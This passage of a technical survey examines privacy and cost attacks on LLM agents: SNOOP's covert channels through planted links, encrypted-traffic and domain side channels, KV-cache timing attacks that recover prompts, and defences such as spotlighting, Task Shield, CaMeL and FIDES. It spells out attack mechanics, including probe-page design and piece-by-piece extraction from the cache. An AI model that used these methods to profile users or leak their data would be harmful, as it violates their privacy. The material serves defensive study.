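Liang and colleagues call this a behavioural covert channel because the attacker designs the page so that the agent's behaviour carries information. They compared six versions. The capacities below are theoretical maximums in bits. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so a choice among four equally likely links carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

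| Channel | What the attacker observes | Theoretical capacity in bits | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Whether the agent requests an optional resource | 1 | Missed requests |
| Choice | Which of k links it opens | log₂ k | Links with similar meanings |
| Count | How often it asks for the next entry, with k possible counts | log₂ k | Caching and the removal of duplicate requests |
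| Sequence | The order in which it opens m resources | log₂ (m!) | Reordered or simultaneous requests |
| Timing | Which of b time intervals its request falls into | log₂ b | Varying delays |
| Size | Which of b size ranges its download falls into | log₂ b | Agents that download the whole file |

The choice channel needs only a list of relevant links, but the timing and count channels need more unusual pages. In the timing channel, the site makes each reference available after a different delay, and the agent is supposed to continue once the one it needs is ready, so the time between loading the page and continuing identifies the reference. In the count channel, the agent steps through a catalogue until it reaches the right entry, so the number of steps identifies the entry.

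To compare the channels, Liang and colleagues offered the agent four references within one subtask of the influenza question. Only one matched what the agent needed. They changed which signal stood for which reference between trials so that a general preference, such as one for the first link, wouldn't look like a successful reading.

| Channel | Accuracy when there was a signal | Trials with a signal | Seconds per probe | Requests per probe | Bit error rate |
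|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 93.8% | 98.7% | 6.4 | 1.0 | 3.6% |
| Binary | 89.6% | 95.8% | 12.6 | 2.0 | 6.2% |
| Count | 73.5% | 90.2% | 15.8 | 3.4 | 16.8% |
| Sequence | 67.9% | 94.1% | 14.2 | 3.0 | 20.4% |
| Size | 62.4% | 41.5% | 9.3 | 1.3 | 22.7% |
| Timing | 58.6% | 87.3% | 26.5 | 1.6 | 26.1% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so even the timing channel carries some information. But the choice channel is far more accurate and takes about a quarter as long. The agent would open a relevant link anyway, whereas the timing signal depends on the agent following the procedure and on delays that the attacker doesn't control. The size channel often produced no signal, since it works only if the agent can request part of a file. All six results come from the same example, so they are better evidence for the large gap between choice and timing than for the small one between timing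 and size.

### How much information a probe carries

Errors reduce a channel's capacity below the theoretical maximum. Liang and colleagues don't calculate the usable capacity, so the following is a separate estimate from their bit error rates. It assumes that errors in the two bits are independent and that a 0 is as likely to turn into a 1 as the reverse. If each bit is wrong with probability p, the usable capacity of a two-bit probe is:

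C = 2 × [1 − H(p)], where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains about each bit after the attacker reads the signal. It is 0 if the reading is always right and 1 if it is no better than a coin toss.

- For choice, p = 0.036 and H(p) ≈ 0.224, so C ≈ 1.55 bits per probe.
- For timing, p = 0.261 and H(p) ≈ 0.828, so C ≈ 0.34 bits per probe.

Choice reveals about 0.24 bits per second of probe time and timing about 0.013, a roughly 19-fold difference. These figures cover only probes that produced a signal. If the other probes carry no information, the averages fall to about 1.53 bits per probe for choice and 0.30 for timing.

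The assumption of independent errors fits the data fairly well. It predicts that the attacker would read both bits correctly in 93% of choice probes and 55% of timing probes, close to the measured 93.8% and 58.6%. The capacities are still upper limits, because approaching them requires error-correcting codes spread over many probes.

The number of bits leaked is also a poor measure of harm. A single bit is enough to reveal whether someone has a particular disease, while many bits about which phone they want to buy may hardly matter.

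### From broad topics to details

Offering more links can reduce how much an attacker learns per probe. With 16 clearly different references, accuracy fell to 50%. If every wrong reference is equally likely, such a probe yields about 1.05 bits, compared with 1.57 for four references by the same method. When the references overlapped in meaning, accuracy fell from 62% to 13% as their number grew.

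Asking a series of narrower questions works better, as in the influenza example. When Liang and colleagues tested this on details four levels below a broad topic, a series of probes identified the right detail 49% of the time, compared with 14% for a single probe that offered all the detailed options at once. The series was still wrong about half the time, so SNOOP also needs a way to recover from mistakes.

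SNOOP keeps a tree of guesses for each subtask. The first pages offer broad topics from a fixed list until the agent picks one. It then generates more specific options from specialist vocabularies, such as the medical subject headings of the US National Library of Medicine, and uses a language model to fill gaps. If the agent has chosen stress, for example, the next page might offer work, family, money and studies as possible causes. Each option has its own address on the attacker's server, so the attacker can tell from a request which option the agent chose.

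Because the agent may ignore a page or switch to another subtask, SNOOP saves each tree and resumes when the agent returns. After a failed probe, it repeats the question. If failures continue, it tries a broader topic and then another subtask. When SNOOP has used all its allotted probes, a language model reconstructs the user's question from the confirmed choices. To build a profile, SNOOP combines the reconstructed questions from several turns of a conversation.

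### What F1 measures

Liang and colleagues score these reconstructions with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of the true items that the attacker found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An attacker would get a low F1 either by guessing every possible illness, which gives perfect recall but very low precision, or by making one safe guess and missing everything else, which gives high precision but low recall.

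For questions, the items are concepts linked to entries in Wikidata, a public database. An exact match scores 1, and a concept one or two steps broader or narrower scores 0.5. Suppose a question involves type 2 diabetes, diet, exercise, insulin resistance and blood sugar. An attacker who recovers the last four exactly but only "endocrine disease" for the first scores 4.5 out of 5 on both precision and recall, giving an F1 of 0.90. That score doesn't mean the attacker recovered 90% of questions word for word.

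The same formula applies to profiles, but the items are facts about a person, such as where they live or what they studied. A language model judges the matches, and two of the researchers review its scores.

### Results on four agents

The main tests used 500 questions from StackExchange and 378 conversational turns from iKAT, a public dataset that includes personal details for 26 fictional users. Liang and colleagues ran Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research, each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The table shows averages over the three models. "Readable path" is the share of runs in which the agent made at least one choice that the attacker could decode.

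| Agent | StackExchange: readable path | StackExchange: question F1 | iKAT: readable path | iKAT: question F1 | iKAT: profile F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 0.97 | 89% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| OpenHands | 100% | 0.87 | 96% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| IterResearch | 97% | 0.85 | 76% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Open Deep Research | 88% | 0.86 | 73% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Average | 94% | 0.89 | 83% | 0.79 | 0.80 |

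The F1 scores for questions exclude runs without a readable path. Scoring those runs as zero would lower the averages to roughly 0.84 on StackExchange and 0.66 on iKAT. The agent affected the results more than the model did. Liang and colleagues suggest that agents that summarise what they read or delegate research may blur the pattern of choices, while an agent that calls tools directly exposes its decisions one after another.

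SNOOP needed an average of only 6.5 probes per StackExchange question and 5.9 per iKAT turn. Its success varied by subject, with F1 scores on iKAT of 0.89 for health and 0.44 for household matters, and on StackExchange of 0.93 for finance and 0.63 for technology. The researchers think the alternatives offered to the agent may be easier to tell apart in some fields than in others.

A language model can write a plausible question from very little evidence, so Liang and colleagues tested how much the agent's choice of links contributed. They replaced the real choices with random ones and changed nothing else. With Codex and GPT-5.5, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.10 on StackExchange and from 0.80 to 0.09 on iKAT. This is good evidence that the information came from the links the agent opened.

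The profile scores are harder to interpret. The attack's average recall on Codex was 1.00, so it appears to have found nearly every fact it was scored on. That is surprising, because a conversation about choosing a university gives an agent little reason to act on its user's eating habits. F1 also varied between users of the same agent, from zero to above 0.9.

In the same environment, Liang and colleagues planted explicit instructions to send out private data. Only 0.38% of attempts delivered the complete secret, whereas the small model in *Silent Egress* contacted the attacker's server in 88% of runs. The two tests count success differently and use different agents, but they suggest that an agent that resists instructions to steal data can still leak information through its ordinary choices. Four existing defences lowered SNOOP's F1 by at most 0.03.

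Users would have had little reason to suspect anything. Codex with GPT-5.5 covered 87% of the concepts in the reference answers, down from 93%, and its answers became 1.3 times as long at the median. The runs also took more time and tokens because each probe adds a page to the context.

### What the attack needs

The attacker must first get a link onto a page that the agent will open. Liang and colleagues made this easier than it would usually be. They saved copies of about 42,000 web pages, ran the agents to see which pages were opened early in each task, and added the link to 2,600 of those, about three for every question or turn. The 94% rate of readable paths therefore applies to an attacker whose links are already on pages the agents open. An attacker who could edit only a few pages would miss most users, although a page on a narrow subject, such as a rare disease, might attract the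 users the attacker wants to learn about.

The agent must also follow the link and then several more. Claude's page-loading tool no longer follows links on pages it has loaded, so this route should fail there unless the attacker's addresses also appear in search results. OpenAI's rule would block addresses that its crawler has never seen, but an attacker could publish pages with neutral addresses, wait for the crawler to index them and then change their contents. OpenAI also checks its Deep Research agent's searches and page visits for information from the conversation, but SNOOP's requests contain none. Liang and colleagues tested SNOOP against four defences but neither company's link rule, so their results don't show how well it would work against those products.

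To build a profile, the attacker must also recognise that several visits come from the same user. This may be easy if the agent runs on the user's computer and always connects from the same network address. It is harder if a provider runs agents for many customers from shared addresses, because the attacker could mistake several customers' choices for one user's. A profile is also less useful if the attacker can't link it to a name, a booking or an account.

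The scores don't measure how sensitive the recovered information is. One of the StackExchange questions asks what a debt instrument is, which would tell a site little about the person asking. The hotel's single link for patients could do more damage than a nearly perfect reconstruction of that question.

An agent could hide its preferences by fetching every link on a page, whatever its user needs. Liang and colleagues propose Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval, a defence based on this idea.

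### Timing when the choices are fixed

Timing was the least accurate of the six channels, but it can remain after an operator has removed the others. If the hotel agent must open the same three pages in the same order for every user, its choices, request count and order reveal nothing. The delay between two requests may still vary, because the agent might check the calendar or reason about what it has read, which can take longer for some users than for others.

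One such delay is weak evidence, since a busy server or slow connection can have the same effect. At 0.34 bits per probe, an attacker would need at least six timing probes, taking more than two and a half minutes, to get the two bits that identify one of four options. That is slow for a single visit, but if the agent checks the same site every morning, the attacker can spread the probes over many visits. If the private fact stays the same between visits, as a chronic illness would, the attacker can also average out much of the random delay.

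Liang and colleagues tested only a timing signal that their own page set up, and only on one example. An agent's ordinary pauses could be harder to interpret, because nobody has arranged for each private fact to produce a different delay.

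## What encrypted traffic and shared caches reveal

Most of the attackers described so far wrote a page or ran a tool or website. A network observer, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, can attack an agent without doing either, and so can another customer of the same model provider. Most of their attacks work just as well on an agent that reads only its user's own files and no untrusted content, though text planted in the agent's input could strengthen some of them.

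### What encryption leaves visible

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides what a message says but not how long it is. With the ciphers in common use:

encrypted size = original size + a constant

An observer who knows the constant can subtract it, and can also record when each packet passes and in which direction. The network needs a readable address to deliver a packet, and the site's name is usually visible too. The user's machine looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), often without encryption, and sends the name again when opening the encrypted connection.

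Many services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it. If every packet carries one token, someone watching the encrypted traffic learns each token's length from the packet's size, and also the delay before it. An answer about a disease uses different words from one about a recipe, so their packets form different patterns.

### Whisper Leak

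McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether such patterns reveal a conversation's topic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained three kinds of classifier to identify the money-laundering questions by the size and timing of the encrypted answers. The test used 20 versions that the classifiers had not seen in training.

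The main score averages the classifier's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100% and a random one about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text says 17 exceeded 98%, but its table shows 12.)

| Model and provider | Best score | Estimated tokens per packet |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, from OpenAI | 98.6% | 1.0 |
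| GPT-4o-mini, from Microsoft | 93.4% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 17.7 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 77.5% | 1.0 |

Sizes usually revealed more than timing. On Mistral Large, the classifiers scored 100% from sizes alone and at most 64% from timing alone. The two results for GPT-4o-mini suggest that leakage depends on how the provider delivers the answer as well as on the model. Sending many tokens at once seems to reduce leakage, but Nova Pro leaked little while sending one at a time, so there must be another factor.

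A government looking for a rare topic needs very few false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they calculated that the attack would find 5% to 20% of the target conversations at 100% precision.

Those figures rest on a small test. For four models, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,350 unrelated questions would cause exactly that drop. A classifier that wrongly flags one question in 2,000 would have about a 31% chance of making no mistakes in a test of that size, yet with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, it would raise five false alarms per target. The evidence that traffic reveals a topic is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an observer could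 search a whole country's traffic for it. The experiment also covered only one target topic and used only single questions. More training data improved the attack on the one model where the researchers tested this, so an observer with more resources might do better.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had addressed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. As of November 2025, some other providers had declined to act and several had not replied. All the measurements predate the fixes.

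### Padding and batching

A provider can add filler of random length to each packet (padding), send several tokens together (batching), or insert fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tried all three on GPT-4o-mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, batches of five tokens from 98.2% to 94.8%, and fake packets from 98.1% to 93.3%. Batches of five worked much better on most of the other models they tested. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. The researchers think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, but the remaining score is high enough that a better classifier could make it practical.

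Random padding hides individual tokens better than it hides whole answers. If a service adds between 0 and 15 random characters to each packet, an observer can no longer tell a three-letter token from a ten-letter one. Over a 400-token answer, however, the random amounts largely average out. Their total has a standard deviation of about 92 characters, while the answer contains roughly 1,800. The observer can still estimate the answer's length to within about 5%, and padding doesn't change the number of packets.

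A packet that batches several tokens can also reveal how many it holds and their combined length. In one example from *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's API sent a packet of 804 bytes. A packet with one token was about 266 bytes, so the larger packet held three. Each token came with 264 bytes of fixed data, which left 804 − (3 × 264) = 12 characters for the three tokens together.

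Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined seven common ways to deploy a language model and found full protection in only one, the large vendors' own chatbots. Protection is often missing between an application and its user. The application's server receives padded or batched text from the model provider, unpacks it and sends it to the user's browser one token at a time. The provider's defence covers only the connection between the two servers, so the text crosses the café's wireless network without padding or batching. An operator who builds an agent on a padded API can easily make this mistake.

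The researchers trained classifiers on medical and legal questions, each with ten possible topics. They did not attack the fully protected chatbots.

| Deployment | Defence | Medical topic identified | Legal topic identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | None | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per packet | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's API | About two tokens per packet | 73.0% | 80.7% |
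| Chatbot built on GPT | Batching, but only up to the application | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot on the researchers' own server | Simulated padding, but only up to the application | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| API on the researchers' own server | Varying number of tokens per packet | 87.4% | 85.6% |

Batching made GPT-4o's API harder to attack than the chatbot built on GPT, but the API's traffic still revealed most topics. The API may have changed since then. McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI added padding to streamed responses, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues list only batching for OpenAI's API.

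NetEcho also tries to reconstruct the conversation. The attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records conversations along with their traffic. They then find the recordings whose traffic most resembles the victim's, and a language model writes an answer that fits the observed lengths. The attacker guesses the victim's prompt, submits the guess to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and repeats. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. Their target was at least 50% similarity in meaning, so a reconstruction could meet it with the right subject but the wrong details. All the medical prompts asked which disease from a given list fitted some symptoms, which is easier to guess than an open conversation.

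### Recognising an agent by its traffic

An agent's traffic reveals larger patterns in its work as well as the lengths of its tokens. For example, an agent that makes images sends a short description, pauses, and then delivers a large file. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built AgentPrint to recognise such patterns in the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent. It divides the traffic into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and passes the counts to a neural network.

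AgentPrint distinguished five kinds of behaviour with a macro F1 of 0.924 and identified individual agents among 50 with a macro F1 of 0.866. Macro F1 gives every behaviour or agent the same weight. In the agent-identification test, all the traffic belonged to the 50 agents and included material loaded from third parties. When unfamiliar agents were also present, the median F1 stayed above 0.80.

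The researchers wrote prompts that made each agent use its main function, which helped the classifier. An email agent that answers a casual health question without using its tools would be harder to recognise. But padding each token would probably do little against AgentPrint, because padding doesn't hide a long pause or a large download.

A person's choice of agents can be private, since someone who regularly uses a diagnosis agent may be a doctor or a patient. Zhang, Deng and colleagues used the agents a person used over time to infer which of 12 broad occupational categories that person belonged to. The right category was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, and for 58.9% across all 923 occupations. The rate was 69.1% for 49 real participants, based on their usage preferences. Picking three categories at random would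 succeed 25% of the time.

### What visited domains reveal

People may run an agent on their own machine to keep their prompts from a model provider, but if it connects to websites directly, anyone monitoring the local network can see which sites it visits. If the agent runs in a provider's data centre, they can see only the user's connection to that provider.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) measured this leak mainly with GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that contacted 65 to 78 domains per question on average. The observer sees the domains but not the full addresses, search terms or page contents. The observer first runs the same agent on public questions and records the domains it visits. The observer then gives a language model five of these questions with their domain lists, along with the victim's list,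 and asks it to infer the victim's question.

For the main set of 20 test questions, GPT-4 scored how well the inferred questions matched the originals on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores averaged 0.77 for the user's aim and 0.735 for the type of source, but only 0.52 for the specific subject. The paper describes this as recovering over 73% of the prompts' functional and domain knowledge, but that figure is an average score, not the share of questions recovered. The baseline is also fairly high, since the inferred aim scored 0.345 with only 2% of the usual domains. Knowing when each visit happened gave no consistent benefit.

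Repeated observation revealed personal traits. Jeong and colleagues created fictional users with 32 traits each and had an agent research three to five questions in each of seven sessions. The attack typically inferred 12 to 14 traits with a score above 0.7, and as many as 19. Health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90) were among the easiest to infer, but an attacker could probably do well on these by always guessing the most common answer. The questions were also designed to reflect some of the traits, as a real user's questions often would.

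One defence runs decoy questions alongside the real one. A single decoy lowered the score for the user's aim from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.565. Each decoy is another research run, so five would make the task roughly six times as expensive. Visiting only a tenth of the domains also lowered the score to 0.61, while a language model's rating of the reports barely changed, from 8.55 to 8.54. For this kind of research, opening fewer sites can save money and reveal less. When a task requires visiting a revealing site, Jeong and colleagues recommend a virtual private network (VPN) or an anonymity system. A VPN hides the domains from the local network but reveals them to the VPN's operator.

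The attack assumes that the user has neither a VPN nor encrypted DNS, and that the encrypted connection still reveals the site's name. With those protections in place, the observer would have to infer the sites from addresses and traffic patterns, which the experiments did not test.

### Why a cached prompt gets a faster answer

A model must process the whole prompt before generating its first token, so reusing results from the KV cache makes that token arrive sooner. This reuse, called prefix caching, works only up to the first difference between two prompts, because the results for each token depend on everything before it. If several customers share the cache, one customer's prompt can speed up another's.

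*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured how the cache affects the time to the first token, using a small Qwen model on an Nvidia A100. With a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it, a cached-to-cold ratio of 0.22 (the paper mislabels this ratio "cold/cached"). With 1,447 shared tokens, the ratio was 0.37 because the cache saved less work. On a laptop with a different model and server program, the ratio was 0.093. Addagada read the A100 times from the server's own counters, so a remote attacker would see the same gap with network delays added.

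### Guessing a prompt piece by piece

Suppose a clinic's assistant fills in a standard form for every patient, and the attacker knows the form. The attack would proceed as follows:

1. A patient's request leaves the completed form in the shared cache.
2. The attacker sends the beginning of the form with a guessed diagnosis and measures the time to first token.
3. They try other diagnoses until one answer arrives unusually fast, which suggests that the guess matches cached text.
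4. They add the matching diagnosis to the known beginning and guess the next field.

Confirming each piece of a secret separately makes the search much smaller. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a ten-token secret has about 10^52 possible values. An attacker who can check one token at a time needs at most 1.52 million guesses.

Many servers don't allow such small steps. The widely used server program vLLM stores text in blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuses only complete blocks. An attacker who knows nothing about a block would face about 10^83 possibilities, but if the text is a form, the attacker already knows most of the block. An eight-digit account number has only 10^8 possible values, and Addagada points out that checking whether a particular number is in the cache takes a single request.

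That check may be harder in practice than one would expect from the ratio of 0.22, which comes from a match of over 2,000 tokens. Matching one extra block on the same hardware would save only about a millisecond. The attacker also can't repeat the measurement right away, because the first attempt stores the guess in the cache and later attempts would match the attacker's own text. They must first wait for the server to delete the stored guess or push it out with other requests. Success rates in earlier studies varied accordingly. Addagada cites one attack that extracted diseases from structured prompts 62% of the time under realistic limits, but symptom descriptions only 13.5% of the time.

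Agents are attractive targets because their prompts often begin with long, fixed tool descriptions or a company's source code. An attacker who recovered this text could learn trade secrets even without obtaining any user data.

### Separate caches or delayed answers

Addagada's defence, KVGov, gives each customer a separate section of the cache. The server calculates a secret value, called a salt, for each customer and includes it in the label of the first cached block. Each later label depends on the one before, so the same text has different labels for different customers. An attacker's guess therefore cannot match another customer's entry. Calculating the salt takes about 1.3 microseconds per request.

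The main drawback is that customers can no longer reuse each other's cached text, such as an application's standard instructions. An agent can still reuse its own earlier turns, which account for most of the savings in a long run. Addagada proposes recovering more of the benefit by adding the salt only where the private text starts, so the common beginning stays shared. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved. Attackers could still try to guess the shared part, which matters if a company considers its instructions secret.

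Mirage, which Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, describe, keeps the shared cache and hides its effect on timing. It counts how many different continuations each customer tries after a sensitive beginning. The first gets a normal, fast answer. From the second on, the server still uses the cache, but holds the answer back until a slow, uncached answer would have arrived:

added delay = max(0, target time − actual time to first token)

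The target is close to the slowest times seen for uncached prompts. Mirage delays every later token by the same amount, because tokens held up behind the first one would otherwise arrive in a burst that revealed the delay.

| | KVGov, whole prompt separated | KVGov, only private text separated | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a correct guess reveals | Nothing through timing | Nothing about the private text | Possibly one answer, then almost nothing |
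| Speed for other customers | They lose the reuse of each other's text | An estimated 93% of the caching benefit remains in one example | Full speed until a customer's second new continuation of a sensitive text |
| Evidence | Addagada measured the leak but only simulated the defence | Addagada calculated the speed but did not measure it | Yan and Zhang ran it on a working server program with three model families |

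In theory, KVGov offers the stronger protection. It reduced the success rate of simulated attacks from 100% to 0%, but Addagada notes that both figures follow from the way the simulation works. The security argument depends on the attacker being unable to produce another customer's labels. It doesn't cover semantic caches, which return a stored answer to any sufficiently similar question.

Yan and Zhang report that Mirage reduced three published attacks almost to the level of random guessing. In their tests, separating the caches raised the median time to first token for ordinary users by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model, and Mirage handled up to 1.6 times as many requests. However, Mirage allows one fast answer, which is enough for an attacker to check a single account number if they can measure the difference. An attacker with several verified accounts would apparently get one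 such check per account. An operator can prevent this by delaying the first answer too.

Mirage may also work less well for agents than for single questions. It treats any new text after the sensitive beginning as a new continuation, and an agent's context grows on every turn. By the published formula, a harmless agent working on a sensitive document would therefore start getting delayed answers on its second turn, unless the operator had marked its traffic as trusted.

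### Where planted content helps the observer

The traffic studies above rely on naturally occurring differences, but planted content could create a larger difference and tie it to a private fact. Suppose the hotel's link for hospital patients leads to a page on a separate domain, or one with a very large image. If the agent runs on the user's machine, someone watching the café's network sees the new domain or the burst of data and can infer that the agent chose that link, without access to the hotel's server log. This provides a way to get information back for attackers who normally have none, such as someone who writes a comment on another person's website or a text-only skill.

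An agent in a data centre is harder to observe this way because its visits to websites don't cross the user's network. The planted text would have to change the traffic between the agent and the user, for example by making the agent do extra work only when the trip is for medical treatment. The decoys described earlier added about 7,000 reasoning tokens, which would take 70 seconds to generate at 100 tokens per second. An observer could see that pause in the encrypted traffic. As with the delays that a website can measure, one pause is weak evidence unless the agent repeats the task.

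An attacker who plants a page can also design it to produce recognisable traffic, whereas Whisper Leak's classifiers had to identify the topic of answers that nobody had designed this way. The attacker can run a similar agent on the page beforehand, record the traffic for each possible private fact, and change the page until the patterns are easy to tell apart.

None of the traffic studies tested this combination. SNOOP's size and timing channels come closest, but its attacker read the signals at their own website. A network observer would have to find the same signals among the user's other traffic. Padding that hides the length of a word would not help much, because the attacker could signal with differences in size of several megabytes or in timing of a full minute.

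## Why prompt injection defences leave cost and timing open

A good defence against prompt injection will stop some of the attacks described so far, but not all of them. These defences check whether a text contains instructions, whether a step serves the user's task, or whether data may go to a certain recipient. A run can pass all three checks and still open two hundred pages, or reveal to the hotel's owner that the user is a patient.

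### Defences that judge text

Filters flag or remove text that resembles an attack. Spotlighting instead marks all untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text, datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, and encoding converts the whole text into a code that a capable model can read. In the system prompt, the operator explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

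The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted order to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made that model worse at ordinary language tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend it only for stronger models. The models date from 2023 and the attack was simple. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the marks work mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. This makes a model less likely to follow a planted order, but the model may still follow it.

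Spotlighting can therefore help against cost attacks and leaks that depend on an instruction, such as an email that tells an agent to repeat its last action. However, the model still has to understand marked text to do its work, and datamarking did not reduce accuracy on the four benchmarks that Hines and colleagues used. The model can just as easily read a list of related links, a false error message or two contradictory sets of terms, none of which contains an instruction. Filters also fail to catch text without instructions, which is why those tested earlier missed both the OverThink decoy and the text of a malicious tool server.

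Marking can also lengthen the input. The version for Gemini inserts a marker token into emails every eight characters. At about 4.5 characters per token, the same spacing would add roughly 17,000 tokens to the 30,000-token page planted in turn 3 of the 20-turn example. Rereading the page on the remaining 17 turns would then take about 797,000 input tokens instead of 510,000. Ordinary pages would grow by the same proportion, so every run would cost more.

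### Task Shield and relevant but excessive work

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) checks whether each step serves the user's goals, even if the step looks harmless. A language model extracts every instruction from a message, including tool calls the agent proposes, then scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction contributes to each goal. If an instruction's scores add up to zero, Task Shield blocks the tool call or warns the agent and reminds it of the goals.

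Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with injections planted in the data. With GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. The share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 50.1% to 69.8%, because the injections diverted the agent less often. They ran each task only once.

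Task Shield should stop the hotel's order to book a suite, or an order to send a hundred irrelevant emails. But reading the two-hundredth page of cancellation terms does contribute to comparing them, and the scoring rule ignores the resources a step uses and how much the earlier pages have already supplied. Following the link for hospital patients would score even higher, since it leads to the terms that apply to this user. A choice that fits the user's needs more closely scores higher but also reveals more about the user to the hotel.

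A decoy problem can use up reasoning tokens before Task Shield has a tool call to block, because the model solves it while reasoning. If Task Shield does flag the decoy in a tool result, it passes on the original result with a warning, so the decoy stays in the context.

The checks also use compute. In a typical turn, Task Shield examines one message from the agent and one tool result. If extraction and scoring each take one model call per item, that adds four calls per turn and 80 over a 20-turn run. A rejected step adds more because the agent has to revise it, sometimes over several rounds. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the text a model-based checker reads can slow the checker. Operators therefore have to decide whether to block or allow an action when its check hasn't finished.

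### How CaMeL works

Spotlighting and Task Shield both depend on a model's judgement, so their developers can report success rates but no guarantees. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, enforces information-flow control with ordinary software instead. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. CaMeL carries out the request as follows:

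1. A privileged model reads the user's request but no emails. It writes a short program that gets the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable, and the privileged model never sees the text.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return its answer in a fixed format, here an email address.
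4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. The address inherits the email's tags because it came from the email.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a policy function checks the tool, its inputs and their tags. It allows or denies the call, and the system can ask the user to approve an unknown address.

Separating the two models prevents the email from changing the plan, but the email can still supply a false address because the quarantined model reads the attacker's text. If the tags and policies are correct, together they guarantee that data reach only permitted recipients, even if the email deceives the quarantined model. CaMeL's designers, whom Willison quotes, write that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may accept them without reading them.

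### How FIDES works

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model plan as it goes. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data are trusted, and the other records who may read them. Combined data get the stricter labels. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text based on both.

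A tool result with stricter labels than the current context goes into a variable, and the model sees only the variable's name. The model can have a quarantined model examine the contents and limit the answer to yes or no, so that an attacker's text influences the plan by at most one bit. Two policies then apply to tool calls:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, must depend only on trusted data.
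- A tool may send data only to people who are allowed to read them.

On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent with GPT-4o, after Costa and colleagues removed misjudged cases. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. But FIDES completed fewer tasks when there was no attack, between 41% and 59% in the four environments, compared with 70% to 99% for the ordinary agent without policies. A stronger model narrowed the gap. In the travel environment, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an early reasoning model.

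### The cost attacks that a fixed plan prevents

CaMeL's design also prevents some wasted resources. The privileged model finishes the plan before the system reads any untrusted text, so an injected instruction to repeat an action can't add steps. The interpreter won't follow a list of related links or reload in response to a false request unless the plan already contains such a step. A malicious server that withholds its result and requests another call would also fail to trigger a chain of calls, although the user would get a progress notice instead of the result.

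Planted text also adds much less to the bill, because the privileged model never rereads it. If the quarantined model reads the 30,000-token page once, the page adds 30,000 input tokens to the run rather than 510,000. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price without caching, those tokens cost 12 cents instead of $2.04. FIDES can save tokens in the same way whenever it keeps a result in a variable.

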